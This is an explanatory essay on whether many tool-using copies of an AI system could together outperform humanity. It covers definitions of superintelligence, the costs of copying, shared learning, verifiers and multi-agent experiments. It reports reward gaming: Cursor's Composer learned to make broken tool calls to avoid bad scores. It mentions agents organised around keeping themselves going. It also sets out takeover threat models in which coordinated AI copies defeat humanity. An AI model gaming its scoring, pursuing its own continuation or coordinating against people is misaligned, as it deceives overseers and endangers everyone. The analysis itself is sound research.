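# Copying AI systems and giving them tools: could their combined ability exceed humanity's?

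## What does the argument claim?

Some AI researchers argue that many copies of one AI system, running at the same time and equipped with tools, could together outperform all of humanity. On this view, the system would only need to do most mental work about as well as a skilled person, because the company that owns it could run a great many copies. The idea grew out of writing on superintelligence (minds or systems far more capable than people), and authors now draw on it when they forecast scientific progress, the future of work, or the danger that people lose control of AI. They disagree about most of the argument's steps, partly because they mean different things by outperforming humanity.

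### The basic terms

The owner of a small bakery asks an AI assistant why last month's accounts do not balance. The assistant runs on a *model*, a trained AI system that its maker keeps as a file of numbers called *weights*. By the time the baker asks her question, the maker has already used a large amount of computation, the *training compute*, to find good values for the weights.

Her request makes a computer in a data centre start a *copy* of the model. A copy, or *instance*, is one running process that uses the weights and has its own task and working memory. A florist who asks something at the same moment gets another copy with the same weights, but that copy has no information about the bakery's accounts unless someone passes it on. Each copy reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Producing tokens also takes computation, called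 *inference compute*, which the company has to supply anew for every request.

Suppose the baker's copy opens her spreadsheet, writes a short program to add up the columns, finds a gap of £340, searches her email for an invoice of that amount and discovers she entered it twice. A copy that pursues a task over many steps like this and acts through tools, rather than only replying with general advice, is an *agent*. A *tool* is any outside program or instrument the agent can use. The baker's agent used a code interpreter and a search function. A mathematician's agent might use a program that checks proofs, and a chemist's might use a laboratory robot.

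Artificial general intelligence (*AGI*) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Many authors use a different threshold, and the choice matters a good deal.

### The premises

Authors rarely set the argument out step by step. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. One AI system reaches roughly the level of a skilled person across most of the work that people do with their minds.
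2. Whoever holds its weights can copy it cheaply.
3. Enough computing power exists to run very many copies at once.
4. The copies' work costs less than the same work by people.
5. The copies can coordinate well enough for their total achievement to grow with their number.
6. Tools let the copies act on the world and check their results.
7. So the combined ability of the copies soon passes humanity's.

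People dispute premise 2 the least. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of a report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, treats it as usually uncontested, since an AGI would be software, which can run on more than one computer.

The word "soon" in the conclusion depends on premise 3 and on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained its first human-level system therefore already has the machines to run many copies. A forum post of April 2024, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, summarizes the argument by saying that a single AGI may replace one human worker, which presents little risk, while a fleet of a million may give rise to a collective superintelligence. The "overhang" is the surplus of hardware available when the first human-level system has been trained. The post also suggests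 that a group of weaker systems might reach human level together before any single system does. Each "worker" would then consist of several copies, so the same machines could run fewer workers and the overhang would be smaller.

A system that satisfied premise 1 would probably have uneven skills. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, points out that current models already surpass people in many respects but still lack generality, so the first AGI would start out superhuman at many tasks. The report adds that its profile might well be jagged, with weak spots alongside the strengths. A million copies with the same weights would all share those weak spots, and adding more copies would not remove them. Tools may fill some of these gaps, which is one reason premise 6 belongs in the argument.

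Premise 5 requires only that what the copies achieve grows with their number, even if it grows less than proportionally. Suppose that doubling the number of copies adds only a fifth to what they achieve. To achieve ten times as much, a group then needs about 6,300 times as many copies. That is very inefficient, but a large enough stock of computing power could run them all, so poor coordination and scarce hardware have to be judged together. Some number of copies will be enough unless the gains level off altogether.

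### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge's annual question, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) listed copying among the advantages machines would have over brains. Unlike a newborn child, a new copy starts with all the knowledge its predecessors have built up. Bostrom was still thinking of a single great mind at that point, and he defined superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain.

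In a book of 2014, also titled *Superintelligence*, he separated three forms that it could take. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives his definitions in the encyclopaedia entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects. Their overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any present cognitive system.
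- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, somewhat as people are more intelligent than other animals.

In its pure form, the argument from copies is an argument for collective superintelligence, which may be less capable than the speed kind. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares two ways of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. A collective also spends effort on communication that a single fast mind avoids. The guide concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could at least as well, with one reservation about the variety of knowledge and approaches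 that a group brings. Bostrom thought the difference might not last, since any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the others.

One reader in the same discussion doubted that adding minds helps much. By this commenter's own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the extra scientists had added roughly nothing. The commenter had not put the data online, and others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. That would explain the same decline without blaming the size of the scientific community, so the count alone cannot show whether premise 5 is false or the problems got harder. It is still a reason not to infer output directly from the number of scientists.

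In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) included three factors in an account of how human-level AI becomes superhuman: AI systems are copied, they learn from one another, and they work on improving themselves. The premises above leave out the third factor, so they do not require the copies to become any cleverer than they were at the start. *AGIs as collectives*, which Ngo wrote a few months earlier, describes a choice that developers may face when they train many AIs together. They can make the individual AIs more intelligent, or they can run more copies and teach them to cooperate at a larger scale. If that trade-off is real, premise 5 does not follow automatically from premise 1, because someone would have to use training compute to make it true.

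The best-known phrase for the idea comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, he described what he calls powerful AI and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By January 2026 the business magazine Fortune (2026) was opening a news story with it. Most of the premises have a counterpart in his description:

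- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- It has the same means of working as a person at a computer, and can control laboratory equipment and robots through that computer.
- It carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, and asks for clarification where it needs to.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
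- The instances can work on unrelated tasks, or together as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

The list doesn't include cost. More importantly, its first item is far stronger than premise 1. Amodei's country combines all three of Bostrom's forms, since its inhabitants are numerous, fast and individually brilliant. A reader may well accept that such a country would exceed humanity's ability but doubt that a country of merely competent copies would.

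Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways by which AI could go from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data. They could find a way of building models that is very different from today's. Many AGI agents could form groups that act as a single agent, such as a company with no human staff. And AI systems could speed up AI research, including their own improvement. The researchers expect progress on several pathways at once, with gains on one helping the others.

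Copying matters to both the pathway of scale and the pathway of groups. Genewein and colleagues observe that running more instances of a system doesn't make any of them more intelligent, but could provide enough of them to staff large organisations that are collectively much more capable. They find it hard to see how millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short of superintelligence. They are less sure how the instances would combine. Human groups, they write, gain from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialisation brings. They consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical models can get the benefit of diversity, perhaps by starting from different instructions. Premise 5 therefore remains open in the most careful version of the argument.

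### What "exceeding humanity" can mean

The conclusion in premise 7 is ambiguous. It could mean any of these:

- The copies produce more in total than all human workers.
- They get better results than any human organisation on almost any problem.
- They would prevail over people in a conflict.

Whether AI copies could produce more than all human workers depends mostly on their number, speed and price. A million copies could each keep a separate set of accounts without coordinating, just as a million bookkeepers can. Total output would therefore rise with every copy even if premise 5 failed badly. The claim depends instead on premises 3 and 4. There must be enough machines to run an enormous amount of AI labour, and customers must find the copies cheaper than people, or the copies will go unused.

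Even a very large number of AI copies could produce less than humanity does. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for every one that people elsewhere can take. If each of the 50 million works at ten times human pace, they do the work of 500 million people, about a tenth of the world's working-age population. They would overtake human output only if, after accounting for speed, an hour of their work were worth several ordinary hours. That is plausible for drug research, but less so for answering customers' emails. Physical work is also a difficulty, because a system without a body needs robots, or people who follow its instructions, to cook, nurse or lay bricks. Premise 6 would have to cover all of these tasks to support the claim that the copies outproduce humanity in every kind of work.

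Genewein and colleagues take exceeding humanity's ability to mean getting better results than any human organisation. They define AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks in virtually all domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, does not count as ASI. The system is compared with the best that a large, well-coordinated group could do, with members from anywhere in the world. As an illustration, they say an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. A system that matched experts on all tasks but did not exceed them would fall between their AGI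 and ASI.

The comparison is with experts from 2010 because people become more capable as their technology and education improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. The 2010 date rules this out, since ten years of work from that starting point would not be enough to build ASI. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system ASI once a large group of people could no longer improve on what it does alone, but decided against it. That bar could be much higher, because people with AI to help them might go on adding something far into the superhuman range. Under the definition they chose, a collective could beat the experts of 2010 and still do no better than today's experts, who have AI agents of their own.

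A group of 30,000 experts would do 300,000 years of work over the decade. To supply the same labour in one year, a developer would need 300,000 expert-level copies at human speed, or 30,000 copies that run ten times as fast. Amodei's millions of instances would be more than enough. Computing power (premise 3) is therefore unlikely to determine whether AI systems meet this bar. Cost (premise 4) matters little for any one problem, because a government or a rich company can run a single project at a loss. The difficulty lies in premises 1, 5 and 6. The copies have to be as good as experts, which is well above the median person, and they have to combine their work at least as well as the best human organisations do. They also need ways to test their ideas. The experts would spend part of their ten years waiting for experiments, and the copies would have to wait for many of the same ones.

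Winning a conflict depends on the opponent. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems with no more than human-like abilities could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, because they could outnumber people and command more resources. Amodei thinks that his country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", if it chose to. Both claims rely on premises 2 and 3 for the number of AI systems, on premise 6 for their means to act, and on premise 4 because copies that earn money can pay for more machines. For these claims, the coordination in premise 5 means sticking to a common plan against people who are trying to stop it, which is different from dividing up a research project efficiently. Copies could divide up research very well while working for rival owners with opposed aims.

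Even if all six premises hold, there would be a conflict only if the copies, or whoever commands them, set out to win one. Karnofsky assumes they would for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for later. Amodei says the key question is whether they would. Fixing the technology at 2010 doesn't help here either, because people would defend themselves with whatever they had at the time, including other AI systems. A collective might win such a conflict without being better than human organisations at almost everything, if it was far enough ahead in a few fields such as breaking into computers or designing weapons. But copies that outproduced every workforce on earth might pose no such threat, as long as they worked on separate jobs for separate customers.

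## What does copying an AI system give that hiring people does not?

A firm that uses an AI bookkeeper and needs another only has to find a machine to run a copy on. To hire a person instead, it has to find someone who has grown up, gone to school and learned the trade, which takes about two decades, and then teach them how its own books work. However, the new copy has the same skills and gaps as all the others, while a new employee might bring something the firm lacked.

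### What a copy contains

A computer can duplicate a model's weights exactly. To start a new copy, a company loads the weights onto a group of chips and gives the copy instructions and a task. The copy has all the skill and general knowledge the model gained in training, but its working memory holds only the instructions and the task.

The company can also copy an agent's working memory. Suppose the baker's agent has spent an hour reading three years of invoices. The company can save the agent's state at that point and start twelve copies from it, one for each month of last year's accounts, and none of them has to read the invoices again. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI system's code to DNA and its memory state to a lifetime's experience. The owner can copy both the code and the memory state, keep a backup, and pause a copy and resume it later.

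The main expense of an AI system is training it, which comes before any copies are made. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), while each running instance needs only a few dozen. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that a firm could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, and so could pay for an education that would make no sense for one employee, such as a doctorate in every relevant field. The essay is openly speculative, and gives a 25% chance that its description of such firms is roughly right. It also suggests that one more copy of a brilliant engineer would cost pennies. That is plausible for making the copy, but running it takes chips and electricity for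 as long as it works.

### The advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. All of them grow as computers become faster or more plentiful:

- **Input and output speed.** Today's language models can take in several books within seconds.
- **Processing speed.** More computation lets a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
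- **Memory.** An AI system's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Independence from particular hardware.** A system can move to a faster or more energy-efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Lossless replication.** Its owner can copy both the code and the memory state, and start or stop copies as needed.
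- **Shared experience.** Copies can store and exchange records of what they have done, and learn from them.

Fast reading, fast thinking and a large memory would help an AI system even if nobody copied it. The case for copies depends mainly on replication, shared experience and the ability to run on any suitable machine available.

The researchers also mention some disadvantages. Biological brains may be more energy-efficient in principle, because they compute with analogue signals. Slow communication may also have helped people think. The researchers cite N. Lawrence's argument that people have to form compact, abstract ideas about the world and one another because they can exchange so little information. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form such ideas.

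Replication and shared experience are also two of the three factors in Ngo's 2020 account of how human-level AI becomes superhuman. Replication supplies more workers. Cultural learning, his term for AI systems learning from one another, makes each system more capable because the rest can use what one discovers. The third factor, recursive improvement, makes the next model better.

In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, Ngo said that people underrate cultural evolution, which spreads human intelligence over many people rather than locating it in any one of them. He also said that a single AI system should be more efficient than many separate systems that have to cooperate, because training adjusts all its parts to work together. He said the reason to expect a group anyway is that copying a trained model takes very few resources.

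### How copies can learn from one another

Cultural learning mostly does not happen yet among AI copies. As Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain in *Learning on the Job*, developers fix an agent's weights at deployment and rarely, if ever, update them. Each update requires training infrastructure and new safety checks, and may cause the model to lose existing skills. During a task, a copy can use whatever it has read, which stays in its working memory. But if nobody saves that memory, an agent that solves a problem for a baker today has to solve it again from scratch when a florist has the same problem tomorrow.

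The simplest remedy is a shared notebook. Tablan and colleagues tested one on 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank, with about 700 policy documents for the agent to search. The agent attempted each task four times. After each attempt it wrote a short rule in the notebook, which it could search on later attempts. When told only whether it had succeeded, the open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without the notebook. When it was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. With these corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Mistral Large also gained 22 percentage points from reading rules that Claude had written, and Claude gained 7 from reading Mistral's.

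These gains are large, but the set-up was favourable because the agents repeated the same tasks and always received correct feedback. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. Even so, Mistral Large with corrections solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without the store, so agents evidently don't always apply the lessons they can look up.

A shared notebook doesn't require copies either, since a different model or a person could read it. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay on how AI agents may change firms, argues that text also has limits. Experts often cannot put into words the intuitions that make them good at a job, and a large organisation's knowledge may not fit into an agent's working memory. The alternative to writing knowledge down is to change the model's weights.

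A company can collect records from many copies of an AI system and train the model further on them. The company behind the code editor Cursor does this with its programming model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company gathers billions of tokens of exchanges with users and turns users' reactions into scores. It then adjusts the model's weights to favour behaviour that scored well, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with live users, edits by the new version were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These improvements are small, but every user's copy receives them at once, whereas a firm can't retrain all its human programmers overnight on one another's work.

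Copies can also share what they have learned without sharing the records they learned from. The computer running each copy calculates from that copy's experience how every weight should change. A central computer then averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies. This works because the copies have the same weights, so each weight plays the same role in every copy. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes a hypothetical, looser version, in which each user's or department's copy learns separately for a while before the developer averages the diverged weights, and the cycle repeats. According to the essay, such averaging often preserves much of what the separate versions could do. But privacy would prevent rival firms from merging their copies, and researchers still have to find reliable feedback for work that is hard to judge.

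Early results suggest that changing the weights is worthwhile. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) updated an agent's weights while it was in use. On the one task they tested, the agent applied more of what it learned to later situations, and forgot less, than an agent that learned only from the text in its context. Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI-level system to be able to learn continually. If they are right, copies would be able to learn on the job by the time premise 1 was true, so today's copies, whose weights are fixed, are a poor guide to the ones in the argument.

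### Why doubling the computing power may more than double output

A country with twice as many workers and machines can produce about twice as much. If it also has twice as many researchers, technology improves faster and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Epoch AI argues that AI systems have a further source of increasing returns, because a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies. The developer can use extra computing power both to run more copies and to train a better model, which improves every copy.

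Epoch's calculation uses *T* for the compute spent on training, *I* for the compute spent on running the copies, and two assumptions:

1. For a given model, output is proportional to *I*. Twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies, which do twice as much work.
2. Training compute can replace inference compute. A developer who divides *T* by some factor *x* can keep output the same by multiplying *I* by *x* to the power *c*.

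A developer can make this trade by training a small model for longer, for example, so that each answer takes less computation. In the other direction, a less well-trained model can attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Together the two assumptions imply that

output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*

Epoch's earlier work puts *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. With *c* equal to 1, its example looks like this, in units of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations:

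| Case | Training compute | Inference compute | Total compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B: twice the copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C: twice the training | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D: both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Case D uses twice the compute of case A and produces four times the output. If *c* were only 0.5, case D would still produce about 2.8 times the output.

The calculation leaves out changes in price. Suppose AI bookkeepers produce four times as many sets of accounts and the price of a set falls to a third of its previous level. Their owner's income then rises by only a third, although computing costs have doubled. The fall in price gives the owner less reason to buy more chips, but it doesn't weaken a claim about how much work the copies do.

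Epoch also expects the trade between training and inference to work only within limits, often a few orders of magnitude. Making any product takes some minimum amount of computation, and beyond a certain point more training no longer improves the work. Output would therefore show increasing returns for only a limited number of doublings.

I think the more serious difficulty is assumption 1, which takes for granted much of what premise 5 is supposed to establish.

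It is reasonable for separate jobs, but much less so for a single research project. When *c* is 1, doubling the training is worth one more doubling of the copies. If, as before, doubling the copies adds only a fifth to their output, doubling both multiplies output by 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, so the developer gets only 44% more output from twice the compute. For returns to increase at this value of *c*, each doubling of the copies has to add more than about 41%.

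### What another copy does not add

Another copy of the AI bookkeeper brings no skill, knowledge or point of view that the existing copies lack, unless someone gives it different information. A newly hired person may have worked in a restaurant and know a tax rule that nobody else at the firm has come across.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compared teams of agents that all use the same model with a single agent playing every role in turn. In such a team, one agent might write a program, another review it and a third format the answer. On seven sets of tasks, including programming, mathematics and travel planning, the single agent did about as well as the team and cost less, because it didn't have to process the same text again for each member. The models were small and are now old, and the tasks were short enough for one agent to handle alone. A large project could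 still finish sooner with many copies. But the result suggests that the benefit of these teams came from dividing the task into steps, which one copy can do by itself.

Copying an AI system also copies its mistakes. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google that replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, so that everything follows a single coherent vision. If that executive misjudged a market, all 30,000 managers would misjudge it too, and perhaps nobody would notice. Shared errors also make copies less useful for checking one another's work.

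Cursor's engineers had been discarding training examples in which their model, Composer, called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a bad score. The engineers corrected the scoring by counting broken calls as failures. When all copies share one set of weights, both a fault like this and its repair can reach every user.

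Human groups get around the limits of their members by specialising. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food. The usual reply to the objection that copies are all alike is that they can specialise too. A company can give one copy the tax code and another the firm's contracts, or train some copies further for a particular job. It could also let a specialist practise in simulation for the equivalent of many lifetimes, then copy it as often as needed. Cursor is already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and kinds of work.

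There is some evidence that groups of agents do better when their members vary. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that the benefit of adding identical agents soon fell almost to zero, while agents with different models, instructions or tools contributed more information that the others lacked. In *TUMIX* (2025), agents differed in their instructions and in how they used tools, and more varied groups did better, though the gains became negligible beyond about 12 agents. However, different instructions may not make agents very different. When agents proposed research ideas in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each additional agent contributed less variety than a fully independent one would have. The paper attributes this to tendencies the models share from training and to the agents' habit of converging on a consensus.

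Further training should make copies more genuinely specialised, but it also makes it harder for them to share what they learn. Once a tax specialist and a chemist have different weights, a change that improves one may not suit the other, so their owner can no longer simply average what they learn. Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in today's AI groups as often superficial and say the gains come mostly from parallel work. They leave open how far near-identical copies can gain from working together.

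## What do tools add?

A tool can make up for a weakness that all copies of a model share. If a model tends to make mistakes when it adds long columns of figures, a copy that can write and run a short program still gets the total right.

### How an agent uses a tool

A language model only produces text. To let it do anything else, a developer surrounds it with an ordinary program, the *harness*, and gives the model a list of the tools it may use, with a description of each. The agent then works in a loop:

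1. The model writes a *call*, a piece of text that names a tool and gives the details, such as a search of the baker's email for "£340".
2. The harness recognises the call and runs the tool.
3. The harness adds the result to the copy's *context*, the text that serves as its working memory.
4. The model reads the result and continues, either with another call or with its answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which a billing agent has one tool for looking up accounts and another for paying refunds. The agent that first reads the customer's message has tools that pass the conversation to the billing agent or to a technical-support agent. An agent can therefore call another agent in much the same way as it calls a calculator, and developers can build whole groups of copies from this one tool-calling loop.

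An agent still has to interpret what its tools return. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes Minecraft contests between teams of AI agents, in which a faulty tool stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the fault and told one another how to get round it, but several copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that nobody could break blocks.

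### What tools do for a group of copies

Tools can help a group in four ways:

- They extend what each copy can do, as code interpreters, simulators and search engines do.
- They store results in files or shared repositories, where other copies can find them.
- They check results, as software tests and proof checkers do.
- They act on the world, for example by making a purchase or running laboratory equipment.

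Developers can measure how much tools extend a model's ability by giving it the same test with and without them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, designed to be hard for specialists and hard to look up. ArxivMath takes its problems from recent mathematical research. The Claude figures below are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The DeepSeek figures are self-reported and come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

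| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.3% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ArxivMath | 90.8% | 91.3% |

On the exam, web search and code added about 8 percentage points to each Claude model's score. Opus 4.8 with tools scored slightly higher than Opus 5 without them. The DeepSeek model gained 17 points, but the company does not say which tools it had. On ArxivMath, tools made almost no difference. Opus 5 attempted 49 problems four times each, and its scores with and without tools differed by one correct answer in 196 attempts.

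Search can also inflate a score if the agent finds the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked those answers wrong. But exams understate the value of tools for ordinary work, because a model can answer exam questions without tools but needs them for tasks like issuing a refund.

Storage lets one copy continue what another began. ProgramBench, a test in the same system card, gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, and asks it to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic ran five episodes per task. Opus 5 started each episode with an empty context but could continue from the code it had already saved. Its code passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first episode and 93% after the fifth. Some of this gain reflects the extra working time, but a fresh copy could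 have taken over at the start of any episode because everything it needed was in the saved code.

An agent that relies on notes can lose much of what it has worked out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on a test in which the model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The second run also cost less, $19,000 compared with $26,000. Copies that hand work to one another through written notes may lose information in the same way.

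Agents have more trouble with tools that act on the world. In *OpenLife* (2026), researchers released six agents on the internet, each organised around keeping itself going. People had to help the agents obtain an identity and a wallet.

### Why many copies need a verifier

Suppose a problem is so hard that a single attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it. No person could make 10,000 serious attempts, but a company with enough chips could have 10,000 copies of an AI system make one each.

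Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.001, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and 10,000 have a more than 99.99% chance. So a group of copies could solve a problem that each copy nearly always fails.

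However, someone has to recognise the right answer. About ten of the 10,000 attempts would be correct, so an owner who picked one at random would have a 0.1% chance of getting a correct one, the same as if she had run a single copy. Checking all the attempts by hand at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. When there are many copies, it is therefore very important to have a *verifier*, which is a test, proof checker or measurement that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones without relying on the agent that gave them.

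When right answers are this rare, the verifier also has to accept well under one in a thousand of the wrong ones. If it accepted 1% of them, the owner would end up with about 100 wrong answers alongside the ten right ones. Running more copies wouldn't help her choose, because both numbers would increase in proportion.

Without a verifier, the owner could take the most common answer, or ask another model to score the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested both methods on mathematics problems, using a small model that is now old. The model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.44% with 10,000. But both methods stopped improving after roughly 100 attempts. Taking the most common answer fails whenever the copies give the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

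*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it when it tested models on 441 hard geometry problems. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. But when a method that used a second trained model helped choose the final answer, the share answered correctly rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

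### When more attempts do not help

Even with a perfect verifier, the formula works only if *p* is above zero and the attempts are independent. In the geometry results, a single attempt was right 24.2% of the time on average. If the chance had been the same on every problem, 16 attempts would have solved almost 99% of them. They solved only 69% because *p* varies from problem to problem. Many problems were easy for the model and needed few attempts, while on others its chance was close to zero. More copies of the same model do little for those hard problems, but a new tool might help if it raised *p*.

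Attempts also stop being independent when agents follow one another. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) warns that agents in a shared environment duplicate effort and tend to herd if they lack institutions, such as rules for dividing resources and reviewing work. If fifty copies read the same promising note and all pursue it, their work is closer to one attempt than to fifty.

Agents that work differently can still get the same results. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, studied eight agents that used simulations to look for porous materials that store methane. They followed different strategies but reached the same limit of about 200 cubic centimetres of gas per cubic centimetre of material. A separate calculation covering the porous part of the database showed that the agents' reports included all nine of its best structures,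 so more agents could hardly have improved the results there.

Mathematics and programming are best suited to repeated attempts because a computer can check each one. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a programmer can run a new version of a program against thousands of tests. Most of the large AI projects that Genewein and colleagues list are of this kind. They include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language.

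Even there, checking can go wrong. Anthropic left out 34 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks because the original program for each failed more than a tenth of its own tests. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which the company called challenging and subjective to grade. It counted a proof as correct only if three AI models all accepted it, and had human experts grade a sample.

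In other fields, nobody can build a good verifier. Suppose the baker asks 10,000 copies whether she should open a second shop. She won't learn which forecasts were right until a year or two after she opens it, and if it fails, people may still disagree about whether the idea was bad or she was unlucky. The copies can give her more arguments and catch errors in her figures, but she has no test to pick out the right answer.

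### Building on what others leave behind

The formula treats every attempt as separate, but tools also let agents use one another's work. Pal, Wang and Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared separate attempts with shared work in a simulation called SwarmWorld. They placed 200 initially identical AI agents on a map with raw materials such as chitin, minerals and kelp. The agents had to collect materials, build devices and write the programs that controlled them, to help the environment withstand droughts, storms and pollution. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a simulator tested whether each device worked, so the results did not depend on the agents' own opinions.

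A device stayed where its maker left it and kept running, so another agent could come across it, copy its program and improve on it. The Vietnamese news site Soha describes an agent that built a device which switched on at a humidity of 0.35. A second agent copied the program, raised the setting to 0.50 and put it in its own device to compare the two.

The researchers also ran versions with less sharing. In one, agents could not send messages, teach or trade, but they could still copy programs. In another, they could not copy programs either, and could detect each other only through physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking supply of material. For comparison, the researchers put 100 agents in 100 separate worlds and took the best result on each measure.

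At the end, the researchers removed the agents, exposed the machines to a series of disasters, and scored how well the machines kept their services running throughout. The shared world in which agents could neither communicate nor copy programs scored 0.0446, about 25% more than the best isolated world, which scored 0.0356. The isolated worlds amount to 100 independent attempts with a reliable way of choosing the best, so sharing a world evidently added something that repeated attempts did not.

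A lead of 25% is modest, though, given that 200 agents built the shared world and only one worked in each of the others. Isolated agents also remained competitive at producing the single best device. The researchers, quoted in Downes (2026), call the advantage "bounded" and say that interaction matters most for building and maintaining a whole set of technologies.

Sharing has looked less useful in other experiments. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents could use tokens either to study one another's skills or to act for themselves. They built on what others had learned, but the groups did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens. One possible reason for the difference is that a machine in SwarmWorld keeps working for the whole environment once an agent has built it, while each agent in the 2026 experiment had to use tokens to learn a skill from another.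 Sharing a world doesn't guarantee success either. Tom's Hardware reports that 50 agents given three hours to build a civilization in Minecraft never really thrived.

### Do people not have the same tools?

People also have code interpreters, search engines and proof checkers, so these tools give AI copies an advantage over humanity only if the copies can use them faster or in greater number.

A company can often copy software tools, such as a code interpreter, along with the agent that uses them, and a copy can read the output within seconds. Cursor describes a group of agents that saved 1,000 changes per second to their shared code. No human team could write or read changes at that pace, even with the same tools.

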